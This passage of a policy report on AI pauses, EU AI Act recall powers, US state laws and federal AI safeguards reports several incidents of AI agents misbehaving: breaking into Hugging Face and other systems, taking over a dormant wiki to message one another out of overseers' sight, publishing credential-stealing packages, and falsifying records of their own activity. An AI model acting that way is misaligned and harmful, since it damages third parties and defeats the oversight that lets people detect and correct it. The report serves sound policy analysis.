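The limits on Astra are the hardest to classify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and Forlini likewise wrote that the company had committed itself to pausing. Yet OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, although the words "halt further development" suggest that it should have. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had not yet confirmed the Critical level. It could also say that by then it had specified stricter controls, and that any work meeting them could continue.

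OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it built a Critical model, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes the standard after it has seen the model can choose one it knows the model will pass. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but a standard published in 2025 would have removed the suspicion.

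In other respects management went further than the framework. The thresholds concern a model's capabilities, and no provision makes a security incident an automatic reason to stop training, but OpenAI paused twice anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in August that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This restraint is informal, so a future management team might decide differently.

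The cancelled launch is a mixture of the two. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, as its promise after the GPT-4o rollback called for, which suggests that the promise had some effect. But OpenAI confirmed the decision three days after it disclosed embarrassing incidents and stopped training, when releasing a deceptive model would have been unusually hard to defend.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

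Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The third version replaced that commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still consider a delay, but only if it thought it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

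The company argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because others would carry on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. The company also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not created the common rules it had hoped for in 2023.

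Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the fuller reporting but worried that without the fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Other critics objected that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A commitment to stop is useful only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that drops it for that reason has given the public very little assurance.

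OpenAI's experience that August is relevant to this argument but doesn't settle it. The company stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone else, and still released its most capable model within a month. A leading developer can evidently withstand a short pause. Anthropic's argument applies most strongly to a pause that must last until someone invents adequate safeguards, which could take years. According to Axios, Anthropic maintained in mid-August that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

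The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition. But if several developers adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards in response to the others while staying only slightly safer than the worst of them.

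### Obstacles to pausing together

When a company pauses alone, competition increases what it loses by stopping (C). Competition can also reduce the harm that stopping would prevent (H), because a rival may build a similar model anyway.

*Illustration 3 (invented numbers).* A pause would prevent 60 million in harm if the evidence of danger is right. Pausing alone costs a developer 40 million, mostly because customers leave for its rival. If both developers pause, neither loses customers to the other, and the cost to each falls to 10 million.

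Alone: p must exceed 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67

Together: p must exceed 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17

The example keeps H the same in both cases, so it understates the advantage of a joint pause. The pressure was particularly strong in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and a delayed model could affect what investors would pay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. Any such tool would have to let each company check that the others had stopped, which is difficult when training happens inside private data centres.

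In the United States, a joint pause could also be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back products is a classic example of one. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could argue that a temporary safety standard differs from a ban on price competition, but the legal risk would be considerable.

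By late September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman had supported the call. TechSpot reported that this had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company can still decide on its own to pause, as OpenAI did, and competitors generally face less antitrust risk when they share information about a security flaw than when they agree on release dates. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same point would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement.

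### The search for a shared limit

A common limit requires something to measure, whether governments or companies set it. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Kaplan debated which measure to use. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

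perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N))

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words each time. At 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that models could not go below without proof of adequate safeguards. The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, needs no human graders, and keeps changing after models get full marks on ordinary tests.

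A perplexity limit would be hard to protect from manipulation. Unlike on most tests, companies would want to score worse, and a developer could make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it any less useful.

The most familiar alternative is to measure the computing power used in training. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed limit.

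Reinforcement learning is a particular problem for a perplexity limit because it can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI had counted its largest reinforcement-learning runs among its riskiest work, and had paused reinforcement learning in August.

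## The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can overrule a developer. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not used this power against any model or opened a formal proceeding against any developer.

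The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. A system is a model combined with an interface and anything else needed for a particular use. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk.

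### From a question to a recall

The table lists the Commission's powers in the order it would normally use them. In the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the market.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model and demand access to it | The information was insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk |
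| 93(1)(a) | Request steps to comply with certain duties | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| 93(1)(b) | Request measures to reduce a risk | Also, testing has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | An intentional or negligent breach, including failure to comply with any of these requests |

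Article 91 requires each request for information to state a deadline and the fine for a false or incomplete answer. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a test.

Article 93 oddly requires the Commission to have the results of an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can ask for a recall, which is far more drastic. This lets the Commission act quickly when testing would take too long, but a provider cannot tell in advance what evidence would be enough to remove its model from the market. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

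Before any of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such commitments would resemble those Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back, except that the Act provides for them in advance. The Commission prefers to start with less formal technical discussions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls these its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

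The measures in Article 93 are called requests, but Article 101 makes them enforceable with fines of up to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to most companies, but it may be too small to make the provider of a very profitable model withdraw it.

*Illustration 4 (invented numbers).* A provider has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, and its model earns €2 billion a year in profit in the EU.

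Maximum fine: 3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The provider would be €0.8 billion better off after a year of defiance and a single fine than if it had withdrawn the model. The Commission could try to fine it again, but would have to repeat the procedure. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also charge a company for each day it refuses to comply. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such "periodic" payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines. Open defiance still seems unlikely, since a large provider would risk losing European customers and the goodwill of European governments. The limit on fines matters more in negotiations, where both sides know how much a refusal would cost.

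### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that EU law already gives companies selling ordinary products. The Commission must state its exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect.

Fines take longer. The Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, then gives the provider at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

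Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

This power may be vulnerable in court. The Act let the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for imposing fines, and a provider could argue that an emergency ban goes well beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the new rules only set out how to do so quickly. Nobody has tested either argument.

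Neither the Act nor the procedural rules set out how a withdrawn model could return. They are clearer about when the Commission can reopen a proceeding it has closed. It can do so if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the risk changes significantly.

### High-risk systems and national authorities

A system is high-risk if it is used for certain tasks in a sensitive field, such as employment or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The system in the benefits office example would be high-risk if the city were in the EU.

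Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the distributors and users. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the national authority. The duty to correct depends on a breach of the Act, so when a compliant system harms people, the authority has to act under Article 82.

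Article 79 sets out what the authority does when it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk:

1. The authority evaluates the system. The Act sets no time limit for this.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
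4. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody does, the Commission normally decides within six months of the notification.

The ban applies in the first country during step 4, so a dispute delays protection only for people elsewhere. In the 15 working days, or three weeks, the benefits system would still wrongly refuse another 4,200 people (200 a day for 21 days). The authority may set a shorter deadline, but the evaluation before it could take much longer than three weeks. Under a simpler procedure in *Article 83*, an authority can also restrict or recall a high-risk system if its provider persistently fails to register it or supply the technical documentation.

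Most of these provisions have little effect yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the provider's duty under Article 20. It did so through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which negotiators agreed on in May. The rules for sensitive fields now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 79 belongs to a different chapter and already applies, but until those dates national authorities can use it mainly against prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

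Many systems will remain outside the high-risk rules even after those rules take effect. The rules generally cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Companies therefore have some reason to launch systems before the rules take effect and to avoid significant design changes afterward.

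The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. But providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The first four months

The Commission had reason to use its new powers as soon as it got them. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its Claude models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report by Foo (2026).

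| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about a wiki its agents took over |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says it can recall models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents |
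| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both |

The August requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety, security, copyright and transparency (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Most recipients had not been in informal contact with the AI Office, so it was more likely checking the whole field than pursuing the companies behind the summer's incidents.

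On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. But the AI Act already gave the Commission this power, and Regnier announced no step towards using it.

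By October, the Commission was formally questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December. The first proceedings could begin that month, although *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision might slip into January.

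Four months is not long for a new regulator, and the Commission may be right to gather evidence before it acts. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests a proceeding could take far longer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that law the closest precedent. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. OpenAI released two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, within three months in autumn 2026, so a two-year case could end after everyone has stopped using the model that prompted it.

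### What counts as a serious incident

The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
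- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack badly. About 700 AI agents took part, but they killed nobody and broke no physical objects, which is what "property" seems to mean here. Read literally, the definition might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

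The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does the same and requires such breaches to be reported within five days. Neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that the Commission's reading is still the better one because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it cannot see for itself.

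Unreleased models pose a further problem, because the Act's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. OpenAI said that an internal model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the likelier basis for the duty to report, and thinks that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. A future incident might involve only internal models, which would remove that basis. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may reach some models that companies never release. However, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers the summer's incidents.

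OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The definition is too unclear for this record to prove that OpenAI broke the law, but the record shows how much the definition leaves to the provider's judgment.

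OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI's leaders knew about this weeks before they confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the incident, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the "undue delay" standard, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

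The Act has a formal trigger for reporting and a formal power to recall a model, but a report does not oblige the Commission to do anything. Whether a report leads to a recall depends on officials' judgement. After a death, a cyberattack or a late form alike, an official decides whether to ask more questions.

### Checking the provider's account

Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office also has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Through these it can get evidence that a provider does not control, the kind that eventually exposed Cruise in California.

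The AI Office can also examine a model for itself. Under the July rules, the Commission can demand any access that suits the evaluation, including the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare for them. It can appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. Until August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill and struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

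Tests can show what a model is able to do, but are less useful for establishing what happened in a past incident. For that, the Commission needs the provider's logs and messages, though some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified the records of their own activity. The Commission can fine a provider for misleading answers, but Articles 91 to 93 do not give it the power to search a provider's offices that it has under the Digital Services Act.

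Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to study one or two leading models closely, but it is a small team to check the accounts of more than 30 providers, some of which release a new model every few months.

### Recalling a model from servers abroad

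Most of the models in question run on servers outside the EU. The Act still applies to them if the provider offers them on the EU market, and a foreign provider must generally appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. The Commission's legal authority over a model on the EU market is therefore fairly clear, but the company controls the model's operation, and the Commission cannot switch it off directly.

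The Act defines withdrawal and recall for systems, and the Commission would probably interpret them similarly for models. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also affects customers who already have the product, by getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a model on the provider's own servers, the two have much the same effect because the customer never holds a copy. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* lists remote deactivation, a software patch, a return to an earlier version and limits on access as ways to recall software of this kind.

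In practice, the provider would close its service to accounts and internet addresses in the EU and tell cloud companies to stop reselling the model there. This is easier than what the US government demanded for Fable 5, because it depends on customers' location, not their nationality. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location. The AI Office could itself test the block by trying to use the model from Brussels.

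The cost would fall heavily on European companies that have built products on the model. Cornelißen advises them to write their software so that they can switch models by changing only a setting, and to rehearse a move to a second provider. If many companies do this, the cost of a recall (C) falls and the Commission's threat becomes more believable.

A recall would largely fail for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Making the provider take down its download page would count as a withdrawal, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power over people who already have copies. National authorities could act under Article 79 against particular systems built on the model, if those systems had been identified. For open weights, the Commission's most useful power may be the interim measure that keeps a model off the market before its release.

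### Reports and audits in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most capable models, but these laws mainly require developers to publish, report and undergo audits.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general must seek in court. The law does not let any official order a developer to stop a deployment. A developer usually has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI finds the duty narrow. An incident in the broadest category counts only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer need only give the date, explain why the incident is reportable, say whether the model was in internal use and add a "short and plain" account of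 events, and the office cannot require a follow-up.

After the Hugging Face attack, an executive order in California called for a wider definition that would cover a loss of control over a model. LawAI wants developers to report escapes and cyberattacks by their models even if no harm results. It also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. These proposals would give California better evidence, but they would not give it the power to halt a model.

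New York came closer to a rule on deployment. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

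Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit that found problems would be stronger evidence than a developer's own report, but an auditor cannot take a model offline. In all three states, officials who wanted to stop a deployment would probably have to persuade the developer or rely on another law, such as a consumer protection law.

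The AI Act allows European regulators to share incident information with American regulators. California officials could therefore learn from European regulators about an incident that California law did not require the developer to report.

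## US federal agencies: a duty to stop using AI that fails its safeguards

Officials in California, New York and Illinois cannot order a developer to take a model offline, but any government can stop its own use of a model. Since 3 April 2026, US federal agencies have had a duty to do this when a high-stakes use of AI lacks certain safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, set out this duty a year earlier in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21.

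### High-impact uses and their safeguards

The duty covers "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who keeps a benefit, and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Human review of the output alone does not take a use out of the category.

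Each high-impact use needs seven safeguards, which OMB calls minimum risk management practices:

1. Testing before deployment.
2. An impact assessment, reviewed by someone at the agency who did not help develop the system and signed by the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitoring for harm after deployment.
4. Training for the staff who operate the system.
5. Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
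6. Human review and a chance to appeal for people the decisions affect, where appropriate.
7. A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to put the safeguards in place. If a use of AI does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". OMB also told agencies to have a plan for taking badly performing high-impact AI out of use "until actions are taken to achieve compliance".

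An agency must stop using a system that lacks a required safeguard, so nobody has to prove harm first. If the benefits office were a federal agency, it would have to stop its system for lack of monitoring, even if nobody had yet noticed the 200 wrongful refusals a day. The weakness is that an agency can complete all seven steps and still run a harmful system. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but OMB set no error rate at which an agency must stop.

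Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

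Enforcement is weak. OMB can ask agencies for evidence of compliance, but it set no penalty for noncompliance, and the memorandum gives the public no rights. Each agency classifies its own systems, judges whether they comply and decides whether to stop using them.

### What agencies did at the deadline

In their 2025 inventories of AI uses, federal agencies listed 445 as high-impact, about 12% of the total. Government Executive (2026) counted 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Outsiders cannot tell from these omissions whether a safeguard was missing or just not reported.

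In April 2026, FedScoop reporters working on *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table combines some of the answers with the agencies' updated inventories.

| Agency | Uses stopped or reclassified | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended any that fell short, number not given | One high-impact use, which it said complied |
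| NASA | Removed any that fell short, number not given | One high-impact use, without a completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Four retired or moved back to pre-deployment | 90 deployed high-impact uses, with all compliance fields filled in |
| State | One pilot retired | Two high-impact uses, with no appeal process listed |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One reclassified as not high-impact | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
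| Energy | Two reclassified as not high-impact | A document-search tool with a waiver |

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update. The Department of Energy's waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that should not have needed one, because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

Agencies may have little use for waivers because reclassification is easier. A waiver requires a risk assessment and annual renewal and removes only the safeguards it names, while reclassifying a use removes all seven safeguards. Brookings matched about 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department uses in law enforcement. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per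 OMB* reports that agencies had put 110 uses in a category for those presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be.

Some of these decisions are reasonable. The two Energy uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which will rarely be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the "principal basis" test is hard to apply when a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI system. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment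 screening.

### Late and missing records

Homeland Security, which had more than 50 high-impact uses, did not update its inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that, in the update, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the safeguards. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers and deleted its safeguard entries without explanation.

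ICE had also retired Hurricane Score, an algorithm it had used since 2019 to estimate whether immigrants awaiting a decision would abscond. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that the score depended partly on how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer monitoring raised the score, which could then justify monitoring the person even more closely. Testing and human review should catch this kind of fault. ICE gave no reason for retiring the tool, so it may have been complying with M-25-21 or may have found the scores unhelpful.

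Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, found similar gaps. Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the department had not done enough to show that its AI met the required practices, according to Mackler. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the inspector general for the IRS examined five uses and found testing documents for only one. OMB required impact assessments before deployment, so on a plain reading the IRS should have stopped any high-impact use without one in April, unless it had a waiver. The IRS instead promised to complete the assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026.

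Even less public evidence exists about the military. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses, though it had counted 378 by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report from GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO recommended that the department define who does what in the forum where its officials resolve problems with responsible AI. The report did not count systems that the department had stopped.

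These records cannot show how many uses ended because of the deadline, since agencies can mark a use as retired without giving a reason, and some gave no numbers. The small number of documented stops is also hard to interpret, because an agency that fixed its systems in time would have had nothing to stop. But the IRS and EPA cases show that agencies could miss the deadline and keep running the AI.

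Homeland Security has since made its own AI rules easier to waive. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the department's ban on improper large-scale surveillance. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use one to exempt the department from M-25-21. But M-25-21 contains no surveillance ban, and the same officer decides whether a waiver is consistent with law and policy.

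### Grok and the case for suspension

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. By mid-2025 users were asking it to undress women in photographs, and in July it produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", as Lawfare recounts. In August a coalition of advocacy groups asked OMB to bar Grok from federal work, citing the duty to discontinue, according to Axios (2025). Four weeks later the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, agreed to offer Grok to every agency. The price was $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

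Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. TechCrunch's *Coalition demands federal Grok ban over nonconsensual sexual content* cited reports of thousands of these images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

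In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J. B. Branch, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the government was obliged to suspend Grok until it had completed a full safety review. Branch reasoned that federal approval of an AI system is never permanent, because agencies have to reassess a system when new evidence undermines their earlier judgement. Branch considered the sexualised images Grok had produced to be such evidence. Experts had warned about Grok's safeguards months earlier, and independent tests still produced sexualised images after xAI said it had introduced new protections. In Branch's view, suspension would be ordinary risk management and would not presume guilt.

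The government's main argument for keeping Grok was that the agreement gave agencies secure access to advanced reasoning models that would improve their work (GSA, 2025). Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors and said that Grok made images only at users' request, sometimes after they had manipulated it. Defenders could add that every large model has flaws and that suspending one company's product might look political. Branch replied that faults in other models do not excuse Grok's, and that a system whose safeguards users can predictably bypass is not under control.

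Branch is right that agencies could have suspended Grok, but M-25-21 does not clearly support the claim that they had to. Its duty to stop applies to particular high-impact uses of AI, whoever supplies it. Asking Grok to shorten a memo, for example, is not a high-impact use. To show that an agency had to stop, Branch would need to identify a high-impact use of Grok that lacked one of the seven safeguards, and the essay does not identify such a use.

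It is also uncertain how much harm a federal suspension could have prevented. Members of the public made the images on X, and they could have continued even if every agency had closed its account. xAI would have lost little money, too. If all 41 agencies that reported using AI in 2025 had bought Grok at the basic price, cancelling would have cost the company $17.22, though it also hoped to sell them more expensive subscriptions. The images mattered to agencies mainly as a warning about how xAI tests its products. But suspension would also have cost the government little, because agencies could get ChatGPT for $1, so even a modest risk might have justified it.

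Agencies kept using Grok, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January that it would also run on the Defense Department's networks. The coalition's letters of August and October had not led to a suspension, so it wrote to OMB a third time on 2 February 2026 (Public Citizen, *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*).

Three countries in South-East Asia acted against the public service itself. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, about two weeks after the flood of images began. Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. The Philippines restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that had caused concern. Malaysia restored it on 23 January, once X had introduced extra safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February after accepting written commitments from X, and warned that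 it would block Grok again if the company broke them. All three governments used the block to get changes from the company. They acted faster than most regulators could complete an investigation, but they relied heavily on the company's promises.

### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 the US government stopped using Anthropic's AI, for a reason unrelated to M-25-21. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited by Brookings, the military had used its Claude model, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, arguing that the law already limited what the military could do and that a supplier should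 not add limits of its own.

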